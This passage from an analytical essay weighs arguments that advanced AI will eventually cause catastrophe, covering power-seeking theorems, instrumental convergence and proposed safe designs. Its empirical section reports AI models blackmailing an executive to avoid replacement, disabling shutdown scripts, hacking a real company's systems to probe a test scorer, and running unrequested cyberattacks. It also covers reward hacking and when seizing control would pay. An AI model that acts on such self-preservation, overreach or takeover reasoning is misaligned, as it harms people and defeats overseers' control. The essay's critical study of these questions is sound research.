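Thorstad's most general objection is that people who think risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. By their own reasoning, we might expect the risk to rise. They need to explain how humanity will learn to manage it, and he thinks the available explanations are weak.

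One explanation for why the risk might fall is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes that it will become more patient, prudent and united, but Thorstad complains that Ord gives few details of why this should happen or how it would reduce risk so much. For example, a world government would look after twenty times as many people as a country with 5 per cent of the world's population, so its reasons to prevent extinction would be about twenty times as strong. Thorstad thinks the risk has to fall by much more than a factor of twenty.

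This last step is doubtful, because safety does not have to rise in proportion to how much a government wants it. If two rival powers agreed to stop building a dangerous machine, and each could check that the other had stopped, the risk from that machine might fall to almost nothing without either caring much more about humanity than before.

In another account, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that risk would rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve when it describes pollution. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose from extinction, so they have reason to spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments for a fall in risk, but he points out that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the risks that worry people most, such as AI and engineered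 diseases, come from technology.

Safety research can also create dangers. For example, a country that learned to deflect asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. Aschenbrenner's result also holds only if societies spend the best amount on safety, but each country would prefer to let others pay.

Thorstad also considers the idea that people will be safer once they live on several planets. Spreading out would help against asteroids, but Ord puts natural existential risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. Colonists on Mars would probably not survive for long against a superintelligence that had taken control of Earth.

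Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has shown risk will fall quickly and steeply. But he does not show that it will stay high, and a much slower fall would make catastrophe avoidable. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent this century and falls by a fifth each century. After a thousand years it would still be about 2 per cent a century, far too high for his purposes. Yet humanity's chance of surviving for ever, measured from today, would be about 35 per cent.

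In a footnote, he also sets aside the possibility most relevant here, that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example if a single system controlled civilisation and managed its risks. A capable AI that really was safe might find and repair weaknesses faster than people could. But people would then depend on that system staying safe, so the hazard rate from other causes might fall while the hazard rate from AI remained.

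### Whether intelligence endangers its possessors

If general intelligence keeps producing new dangers, the risk might not fall at all. Klotz (2026) argues that it may keep producing them in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, a preprint that draws on evolutionary biology. Klotz questions the common assumption that intelligence helps a species survive, pointing out that *Homo sapiens* has existed for only about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. Researchers associate surviving mass extinctions with traits such as small bodies and flexible diets, but not with intelligence. One study that Klotz cites found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction, partly because they have fewer young and take longer to raise them.

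The argument depends mainly on what Klotz calls the "existential risk paradox", which is that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that leads a species to threaten its own existence. Physics let people build nuclear weapons, and genetics may let them make new diseases. Klotz thinks this problem is inherent in intelligence, because the ability to change the world fundamentally will exceed the ability to predict the results. A well-aligned AGI would have the same problem, so aligning it would not remove the danger.

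The comparison with other species is weak evidence for this. Horseshoe crabs are famous because they survived, and countless other species without much intelligence did not. Klotz acknowledges this bias. The comparison also sets one species against whole groups. "Sharks" and "cyanobacteria" each include many species, most of which may have gone extinct while the group survived. Above all, there is only one example of a species with human-level intelligence, and it is still alive, so nobody can work out a long-run extinction rate for such species.

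Klotz's point about mass extinctions is similarly limited, because no animal in the path of an earlier asteroid could have detected it or tried to deflect it. Those events therefore don't show what human-level intelligence could do. Klotz accepts that intelligence might one day prevent an extinction, but argues that people have so far created existential risks faster than they have learned to manage them.

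That reply is the strongest part of the argument because it addresses whether the hazard rate rises or falls. But it rests on a short period of history, and people have also removed some old dangers, for example by eradicating smallpox. Because a capability has both good and bad uses, risk may never reach zero, but it doesn't follow that the yearly risks must add up without limit.

There is a further gap when the argument moves to AI. Klotz's evidence is about dangers that a species creates for itself, but an AGI that endangered its own existence would not necessarily endanger people. It might damage its own software and stop working. A threat to humanity requires a separate argument, for example that the AGI changes the environment people live in, or that people have come to depend on it. Klotz calls the evolutionary evidence suggestive and says that an AGI might be designed to avoid the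 problem, though he thinks its builders should have to show this. (Selection among competing AI systems is a different evolutionary argument, which does not rely on the history of animals.)

Growiec and Prettner (2025) model a similar worry in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their model, an AI has taken over the economy and makes it grow quickly. Even a superhuman AI cannot foresee all the consequences of its actions, so the side effects of growth raise the risk of human extinction, while spending on safety lowers it. If people can still correct the AI's goals, Growiec and Prettner expect it to account for the growing risk and spend enough on safety to reduce it. If its goals became fixed before anyone recognised the danger, it might spend nothing on safety, and extinction would then be certain given unlimited time.

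In one version of the model, the hazard rate rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds the same small amount to it each year. If consumption starts at the model's minimum level, humanity's expected remaining lifespan is √(π/(2εg)) years, where g is the growth rate and ε is how strongly consumption affects the risk. If g is 30 per cent and ε is 0.0001, the hazard rate would rise by only 0.003 percentage points a year, but humanity would last about 229 years on average. Growth of 5 per cent would extend this to about 560 years.

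The formula shows how quickly a population that starts out almost perfectly safe can die out as a hazard rises, though Growiec and Prettner assume the link between growth and extinction. In their model, extinction is certain if the AI takes over, keeps raising the risk and never spends resources to reduce it. Any of these conditions could fail, so the model describes one way the strong claim could be true but doesn't show that AGI must follow it.

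### Why "eventually" needs a date

Saying that AI will "eventually" cause a catastrophe leaves out how soon to expect one. Someone who thinks the hazard rate is 1 per cent a year and someone who thinks it is one in a billion a year can both say it, and if the rates are constant, both are right given unlimited time. But the first expects an even chance of catastrophe within 69 years, and the second within about 693 million years.

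Without a date, the argument from accumulated risk applies equally to any danger with a constant hazard rate, including asteroids, so it gives no special reason to worry about AI. It also does not show that AI would be what ends humanity. Suppose AI adds a constant risk of 0.01 per cent a year and all other dangers together add 0.09 per cent. Catastrophe is eventually certain, but the chance that AI causes it is only about one in ten, because something else will probably happen first. If AI also reduced the other dangers to 0.04 per cent, the chance that AI causes the catastrophe would rise to one in five, even though the total annual risk would fall by half.

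The date also affects what people should be willing to do. Growiec and Prettner consider a planner who wants the best for humanity and must choose between 1.75 per cent growth with no AI takeover and 30 per cent growth that ends in certain extinction. In one of their calculations, a planner who discounts future welfare by 3 per cent a year accepts the faster growth if extinction is at least 196 years away. At a discount rate of 0.2 per cent, extinction has to be about 3,570 years away. With no discounting, the planner never accepts it. These figures depend on assumptions about how much people value extra wealth, and many readers will reject trading humanity's survival for growth on any terms. But even a planner who is willing to make that trade needs to know roughly when extinction would happen.

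A claim of inevitability is much easier to assess if it specifies a period. Suppose someone says that an AGI kept running for the next thousand years has at least a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever people do. Forecasts over a thousand years are very uncertain, but this one implies that no safeguard can bring the average hazard rate below about 0.23 per cent a year. A critic can then ask what would keep the rate that high.

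## Whether general intelligence leads to seeking power

One answer to what would keep the risk from AGI high is that almost any capable system would have reason to seek power, whatever its goal. An AGI could then become a threat without any hostile aim, and its builders would have to work against the tendency. This is the main argument for the default claim. In outline:

1. Sufficiently capable AI systems will pursue goals.
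2. Those goals may differ from what people want, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Most goals give a system reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources (instrumental convergence).
4. A capable system that succeeds in getting those means will threaten people.

The argument assumes only that an AGI's goals may differ from ours, so it shows only that an AGI could become a threat. To show that an AGI would become a threat by default, it needs the stronger premise that the goals will usually differ by enough to matter unless someone takes special care.

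The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, so his conclusion is a form of the default claim. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out orthogonality and instrumental convergence as two separate theses.

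Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most forceful recent case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot choose what AI systems end up wanting, because they grow the systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece. In their view, a superintelligence would probably want strange things that it could get more easily without people, and it would win any conflict with them. Their conclusion is about superintelligence built with anything like current methods, so they defend a severe form of the default claim but leave open whether some future method could work.

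The argument does not depend on Good's intelligence explosion. Krakovna (2015) wrote in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* that she would expect general AI to pose an existential risk even if she knew such an explosion was impossible. Even if a system took several years to become dangerous, governments might react too slowly.

### Whether capable systems would have goals

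In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. This makes it true by definition that intelligent systems pursue goals, but an AGI might not fit that definition.

Omohundro also argued that capable systems would come to pursue goals more consistently. Suppose a traveller prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for each move to a preferred city. After three moves the traveller is back at the start and $30 poorer. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a numerical score to each possible outcome. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to look for inconsistencies in its own preferences and remove them if that didn't take too many resources,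 even before anyone had exploited them.

This argument supports the claim that a system's preferences would be consistent, but it gives little evidence about what those preferences would be. A system could rank every outcome in which it obeys an instruction to stop above every outcome in which it ignores one. Its preferences would be consistent, and it would stop when told. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that it may not be obvious that artificial agents optimise goals in this sense at all. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a more basic doubt by asking why an AI could not play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything, just as most technology now works without wants.

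A better reason to expect goals is that customers will pay for systems that pursue them. Holden Karnofsky makes this case in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on his blog, Cold Takes. Someone who asks an assistant for a great television at a great price wants it to work out for itself how to find one. Karnofsky assumes that developers will keep trying to make systems more independent and inventive in getting results. That seems right about current commercial incentives, though it leaves open whether developers could get the same work from designs without goals of their own.

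### Whether the goals would differ from ours

Bostrom supports the orthogonality thesis by pointing out that planning can serve any goal. A system that is very good at prediction could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach. He does not claim that every combination of intelligence and goal is equally easy to build, and he allows for exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

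The thesis depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. But the argument also depends on a machine that outperforms people in nearly every field, and people use their intelligence partly to ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. If "intelligence" includes that ability, it is less clear that a superintelligence could keep pursuing a goal like counting sand. If it doesn't, the machine lacks an ability that people have, and proponents need to explain why it would still outperform them.

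Defenders reasonably reply that a system can understand a moral argument without acting on it. Krakovna compares this to how people understand what evolution selected them for, yet eat sugar and ignore the "goal" behind their taste for it. An AI might understand human values perfectly and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do. Bostrom adds that even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a system might plan extremely well without being able to grasp them. Breaking into computers and persuading people do not seem to require doubting one's own goals, so a machine without such doubts could still be very dangerous.

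Orthogonality therefore still holds as a claim about which minds are possible, but it doesn't show which minds developers are likely to build. In the interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that a forecast has to consider the process that produces a technology, and that a process which favours harmless designs may outweigh the fact that most possible designs are harmful. He gave the example of an aeroplane's windows. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, since only one combination has them all closed, but nobody expects airlines to fly with open windows, because engineers choose the design.

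Training favours useful behaviour, but it can also favour behaviour that only looks useful. Thorstad collects several examples. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys in places where keys were scarce enough to be worth collecting. In a place full of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. The reward was wrong in the tomato case, while the second agent's reward was adequate for the training environment but the agent learned a goal that did not match that reward elsewhere.

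Karnofsky argues that human judges would make this worse. Suppose a judge trains a system by marking its answers, and is wrong about 2 questions in every 100. A system that always tells the truth gets 98 good marks, while one that says whatever the judge believes gets 100. Training would slightly favour the dishonest system, although the two agree on almost every question. How much this matters depends on how often judges make mistakes and on whether honesty is easier to learn than telling judges what they believe. The argument does weaken Garfinkel's comparison, since an engineer can see whether a window is open but may not be able to tell whether an answer was honest.

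Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misalignment but doubts that it will be severe. A system that gave slightly too much weight to people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. He also thinks that language models have made an older worry less convincing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours to run more experiments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best available. It refused and explained that the purpose of curing cancer was to prevent suffering.

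This is good evidence that a modern system can correctly interpret a badly worded instruction. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do if it could carry out such a plan. GPT-4o was answering a question, and its training strongly rewarded a humane answer, so a system whose only goal was approval would have given the same one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the danger comes from a system's goals, and they would not expect better understanding to remove it. But Thorstad is right that none of the known training failures is nearly as severe as the argument requires, and that many of them involved very simple systems.

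### Why different goals might need the same means

Omohundro illustrated instrumental convergence with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot has reason to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more chess. It also has reason to acquire more computers, because they would help it play better, and its goal does not include avoiding harm to others in the process. Omohundro said that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

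Bostrom makes a similar argument with more qualifications. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent survives and keeps the same goal. For software, he thinks keeping the goal matters more than surviving, because a program could let one copy of itself end while another carried on. He also dislikes the word "drive". People file tax returns to avoid trouble, whatever else they want from life, but nobody feels a drive to do it. Similarly, a system might resist shutdown purely because it calculates that doing so would serve its goal.

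*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) put part of this reasoning in mathematical form. For example, suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. It cares only about the reward in its final state, and the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best policy avoids shutdown three times in four. If staying on led to 99 final states, the best policy would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100.

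The result does not require knowing the distribution. Any four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 5 and 9, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The largest reward falls on shutdown in six of them and on one of the other states in 18. This is roughly what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" when they prove that most reward functions favour keeping options open.

They measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the possible reward functions:

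POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward that the best policy would collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, which the agent cannot affect. E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only a single random reward. A state from which the agent can choose among three final states has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards.

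The same reasoning applies to more complicated settings. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. Turner and colleagues show that most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers optimal policies, which always make the best possible choice, in environments with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but expect the main conclusions to apply to those systems too. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent towards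 different outcomes.

The goal that a system learns can differ from the reward that developers use to train it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power insofar as they optimise the reward function they were trained on. The agent that collected keys did not optimise its reward outside its training environment. A system like that might seek more or less power than the theorem suggests, because the theorem describes a goal that the system does not have.

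Developers also don't choose rewards at random. If they give the shutdown state a reward of 0.9, while the other three rewards are still random numbers between 0 and 1, the best policy avoids shutdown only if at least one of the three exceeds 0.9. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when all four rewards are random. The chance falls even though staying on can still lead to three times as many final states as shutting down.

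Someone could reply that random goals represent our ignorance about an AI's actual goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses them this way, defining instrumental convergence by what an agent with a randomly generated utility function would probably choose. That is reasonable if we know nothing about the AI's goals, but we know something about the people who train it and the data they use. The result is therefore a starting point for estimating how likely an AI is to seek power, and evidence about its training should raise or lower that estimate.

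Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose a person can help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If we reassign that person's values among the four outcomes in every possible order, most orders put a crime first. This doesn't show that a kind person is kind by luck, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. He thinks a superintelligence that could learn morality, even imperfectly, would be in a similar position.

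His other example uses the theorem to reach the opposite of its usual conclusion. Suppose the developers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine final states and staying on still has three, the best policy enters Dreamland three times in four. Either developers can make an AI safe by adding enough of these states, or a sensible agent would see that the nine states are nearly the same and value them alike, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

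Defenders can escape this dilemma by specifying which differences the agent cares about. An agent whose goals concern the outside world can do little to achieve them from Dreamland, however many different states are possible there, while staying on lets it bring about many different outcomes. This reply seems fair, and it applies to many of the jobs people would give an AGI. But it adds a premise about what the agent's goals are, and the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed to need no such premise.

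### What random desires would favour

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random and can concern how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. He assumes that no possible world is more likely than another to satisfy her, and that how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes the others. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either. With n acts, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, which is at least 25 per cent when there are three.

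He does find that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that allow more choices later. The second of these most clearly matches Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia will have to choose between a and b, and that changing her desires would make her choose a. If she keeps her present desires, she can pick whichever of the two she now likes better. She should therefore change them only if she likes getting a with changed desires more than getting either a or b with her present ones. If how much she likes each of these three outcomes is drawn from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

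*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this part of Bostrom's list on different grounds, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. The two results are compatible, since an agent might be likely to keep its goals in many situations even if abandoning them would not be irrational.

The bias towards more choices resembles Turner and colleagues' theorem, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends a game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying and face the same decision again if she lives. Playing can lead to many more choices, so, other things being equal, random desires bias her towards playing. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to name a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but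 they probably won't say either.

Gallow concludes that the biases give at most weak support to the view that superintelligence would bring catastrophe by default. His argument is convincing for an agent with random desires, but Karnofsky expects developers to train for ambition. A company that wants its AI to build the most successful snack business in the world is selecting for a system that benefits from money, influence and time. Resolving the dispute therefore requires knowing which goals training produces, and Gallow himself says that finding out will take empirical work.

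### How much power a system would seek

Even an agent that seeks power may not seek enough to threaten humanity. Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help most agents achieve their goals, that most agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Gallow adds that an agent has to weigh what it would take to get power. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to spend his life trying to become one.

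Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future would gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else. As they use the word, a system could gain power by learning medicine in order to help more patients.

Whether an AI would benefit from trying to seize control depends on what it could get without doing so. Suppose it could achieve 90 per cent of what it wants by cooperating with people, while trying to seize control would give it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Trying to seize control is the better bet only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. If cooperation would achieve just 1 per cent of what it wants, any chance above 1 per cent is enough.

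It therefore matters a great deal whether a system's goal has a natural limit and how capable the system is. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a pint of milk quickly would lose time by taking over the dairy, but one whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer. Greater ability raises the chance that seizing control would work, so a system with the same goals might cooperate at the level of an AGI and become dangerous as a superintelligence. Good behaviour by a weaker system is thus limited evidence about a stronger one, even if their goals are the same.

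A system that cared about people would treat harm to them as a reason not to seize control, and might refuse to do it however likely it was to succeed. The argument that a capable AI would seek power by default is therefore much weaker for a system with several goals, including decent ones, than for a system that maximises one thing. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that training gives developers no reliable way to instil decent goals.

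### What AI systems have done so far

Garfinkel argued in 2020 that if systems improve gradually and have deep safety problems, smaller failures should appear before catastrophic ones. Some failures have appeared, and they fit parts of the argument that general intelligence leads to seeking power, but it is much harder to tell why the systems behaved that way.

In 2025 Anthropic published simulations in which an AI handled a fictional company's email. The AI learned that the company planned to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the replacement. This resembles the self-protection that Omohundro predicted, although Anthropic had designed the scenario to make blackmail an obvious move and leave few alternatives. A model trained on many thrillers might also continue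 the story the way a thriller would. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail far more often when it treated the situation as real in its written reasoning than when it treated it as a test. That is evidence against the idea that the model was playing along with an exercise, though written reasoning does not always show what caused the behaviour.

Shutdown tests have a similar problem. Also in 2025, the research group Palisade gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a script would shut down their computer before they had finished. Some OpenAI models disabled the script, occasionally even when told to allow the shutdown. They might have done this because they wanted to survive, or because they had learned to finish their task and treated the script as an obstacle. When researchers at Google DeepMind later stated explicitly that the shutdown took priority over the task,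 the models they tested stopped resisting. This suggests that confusion over conflicting instructions explained much of the behaviour. The result is only partly reassuring, because instrumental convergence predicts that an AI will resist shutdown in order to finish its work, and real instructions are often ambiguous.

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. METR concluded in an August report that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by working out how the test's scorer operated, rather than by stealing the answers. The break-in was a means to another end, which supports the idea that ordinary tasks can lead AIs to use harmful methods. It is weaker evidence of a wider drive to power, because the agents' task had already pointed them towards hacking, and wanting to understand a scorer is very different from wanting lasting control over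 people. The agents were still unsafe without such a drive, since they carried out an attack that nobody had ordered.

AISI has since measured unrequested attacks in controlled simulations. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that an early version of Astra, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs. The figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. Because these percentages count only completed attacks, the rise could mean that Astra was more willing to exceed its instructions, or that it tried about as often and succeeded more. The difference matters for the default claim because, if only ability rose, the older model already had the inclination and better systems are acting on it more effectively.

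On the other side, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low in a September 2026 system card. The company knows its own model better than any outsider, but it also has a commercial interest in a low rating. Nor does a low rating establish that a model has good goals, since a model with bad goals would pose little risk if it had few opportunities to act on them.

Checking when such behaviour appears during training can help researchers find its cause. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) does this with saved versions of OLMo-3, an open model from a line trained partly on problems whose answers a program can check. Its test, InstrumentalEval, has six kinds of task based on the classic list of drives. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for signs of instrumental reasoning, and the main measure is the share of answers that score at least 0.5. If that share rose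 as training rewarded the model for getting results, it would support the view that pursuing goals leads to power-seeking. If the share was already high before that training, imitation of human writing would be a better explanation. The cut-off can mislead, because a model whose scores all moved from 0.49 to 0.51 would go from a rate of zero to 100 per cent even though its answers had hardly changed. The test also scores what a model writes, and a model can write about seeking power without being disposed to seek it.

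## Whether dangerous systems have to be built

The argument that capable AI would seek power applies only to systems that pursue goals. Developers might avoid this risk by building general AI that has no lasting goals. People might also never build general AI, because it is impossible or because they choose not to.

### General intelligence without lasting goals

Much of the intellectual work an AGI would do ends with an answer. A system that names the ten most promising drugs for malaria needs to know a lot of chemistry, but it can stop once it has named them. Testing those drugs on patients for three years requires somebody to keep pursuing the goal and choose each step based on the last. A doctor could do that while consulting the AI, in which case the lasting goal would be the doctor's and not the AI's.

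In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed building general AI as a large collection of AI services, each of which does a bounded task. Some of these services develop new ones. If a hospital needed software to read a new kind of scan, a development service would interpret the request, suggest designs, build one, test it and deliver a product that only reads those scans. The collection could eventually do almost any task people wanted, so it would be general, even though no single part was a general agent.

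Drexler's main example is translation. An excellent translator might need to know psychology, history and engineering, but its task ends at the end of the text. Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis to counter the argument about power. The thesis implies that even a very intelligent system can have a small, short-term goal that gives it little use for survival or extra resources.

The services might still behave like an agent when combined. Suppose a company uses one service to set prices, another to write advertisements and a third to lobby politicians. Each finishes its task within minutes, but the company starts them again every morning, and together they pursue its profits for decades. Drexler acknowledges that researchers need to study how to prevent such agent-like behaviour from emerging. He also warns that the services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier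 to build.

Drexler's more doubtful claim is that general agents would offer buyers nothing compelling beyond what the services provide. Someone who has to choose and connect fifty services may prefer one assistant that does everything. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, which Drexler wrote after the release of GPT-4, still presents general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. The leading companies have mostly trained one broad model instead and then given it many jobs.

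### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists who founded modern deep learning, wants to keep goals out of the broad model itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" with plenty of intelligence, few ways to act and no goals. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If an engineer asked how likely a bridge was to fail within ten years, the system might answer 3 per cent, without preferring either outcome.

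Ordinary language models learn by imitating text, which people write for their own purposes, including to deceive. The Scientist AI would instead treat such text as evidence. If a minister claims that a dam is safe, the training data would record that the minister made the claim and leave the safety of the dam as a separate unknown. A user could then ask about the dam itself and get an estimate of whether it is safe, rather than just a guess at what a minister would say.

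Training would also have to ignore the effects of the system's answers. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a bank will fail, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the developers kept the version with the best record after release, they might select one whose forecasts cause bank failures. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) rule this out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* by training the predictor on a fixed dataset and forbidding the developers to choose between versions based on what happens after release. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also suggested asking the AI for forecasts about an imagined world in which its answer affects nothing.

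The 2026 paper offers a mathematical argument that this kind of training would rarely produce a dangerous predictor. In simplified form:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

At each level of accuracy, some share of the possible predictors is dangerous. R is the largest such share before training makes some predictors more likely than others, and C is the most by which training could multiply it. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

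The argument for a small R is that harms that are difficult to cause require many wrong answers that fit together. Suppose a plot has 20 steps and succeeds only if the predictor misjudges every one as safe. If it has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging each step, independently, it will misjudge all 20 with probability 1 in 10²⁰. But mistakes often share a cause. A predictor that had never seen data about some poison might misjudge all 20 steps. Bengio and colleagues accept that the data may not reveal every hazard, and their guarantee covers only hidden goals, not mistakes with other causes.

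They have not measured C or R either, though they give reasons to expect both to be small. The step that separates claims from facts has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm. The guarantee also does not cover misuse, interactions between several predictors, or agents that people build on top of a predictor.

A user could turn the Scientist AI into part of an agent, even though the predictor itself would still have no goals. The user could ask what an agent would do next to make as much money as possible, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025 and proposed using a second copy to estimate the harm each answer might do and block the dangerous ones. That protects people only if the operator leaves the second copy on, and Bengio and colleagues add that laws and treaties would also be needed.

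The project has moved from a proposal to a research programme. Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced the safety argument in July 2026. For now, the team wants to make a guardrail for existing commercial models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. LawZero says it is still working towards the full Scientist AI.

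Bengio has also become more ambitious, arguing in an interview recorded in April 2026 with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that developers could turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. According to Wiblin's summary, critics doubt the approach would be so sound in practice and think it may come too late, because the leading models improve so fast and are so expensive to match. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so a late arrival would weaken the guardrail too.

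### Goals with limits built in

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects advanced AI to have goals and wants to build in limits alongside them. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes a system that uses a learned model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then picks those with the lowest "cost". The designers fix part of the cost permanently, and the system learns to predict the rest. LeCun has since argued that designers could put safety rules into the fixed part. For example, a household robot might assign a very high cost to swinging a knife near a person.

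A chatbot's training makes it less likely to give a harmful answer, but a user can sometimes still get one with a clever prompt. LeCun's proposed system would check every plan against its safety rules before acting, whatever the user said.

The check can fail when the system's predictions are wrong. Suppose the robot considers 10,000 plans for clearing a kitchen, and its model of the world wrongly rates ten of them as safe and extremely quick. The robot will probably choose one of those ten, because it is looking for the plan it rates best. The rules are also hard to write. Designers can describe a knife near a person fairly precisely, but it is much harder to describe manipulation without also ruling out honest persuasion. A system with a lasting objective might also resist attempts to change its rules, unless another rule reliably prevented that.

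LeCun thinks people exaggerate the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover. According to the broadcaster TVW, he considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger, because people will get most of their information through AI.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if a safe design works, people may choose a more dangerous one because it is more useful. The essayist Gwern Branwen made this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, since updated). By a "tool" he means an AI that only supplies information and leaves people to act on it. He thinks agents will beat tools in two ways.

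The first is speed. Suppose an AI takes five minutes to assess an insurance claim and a clerk takes another five to approve it. If a new model is ten times as fast, the claim takes five and a half minutes. If the company also removes the clerk, it takes 30 seconds. The faster the AI becomes, the more the company gains by removing the person. Branwen notes that in chess contests where people and programs played together, the people at first made most of the decisions, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of the people's mistakes.

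Branwen also argues that agents learn better, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and when to think for longer can learn more from the same resources. He adds that an agent can always decline to act, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. That argument holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, and it leaves out the consequences of the agent's mistakes. Branwen concedes that regulation and fear of disaster could slow or stop the spread of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

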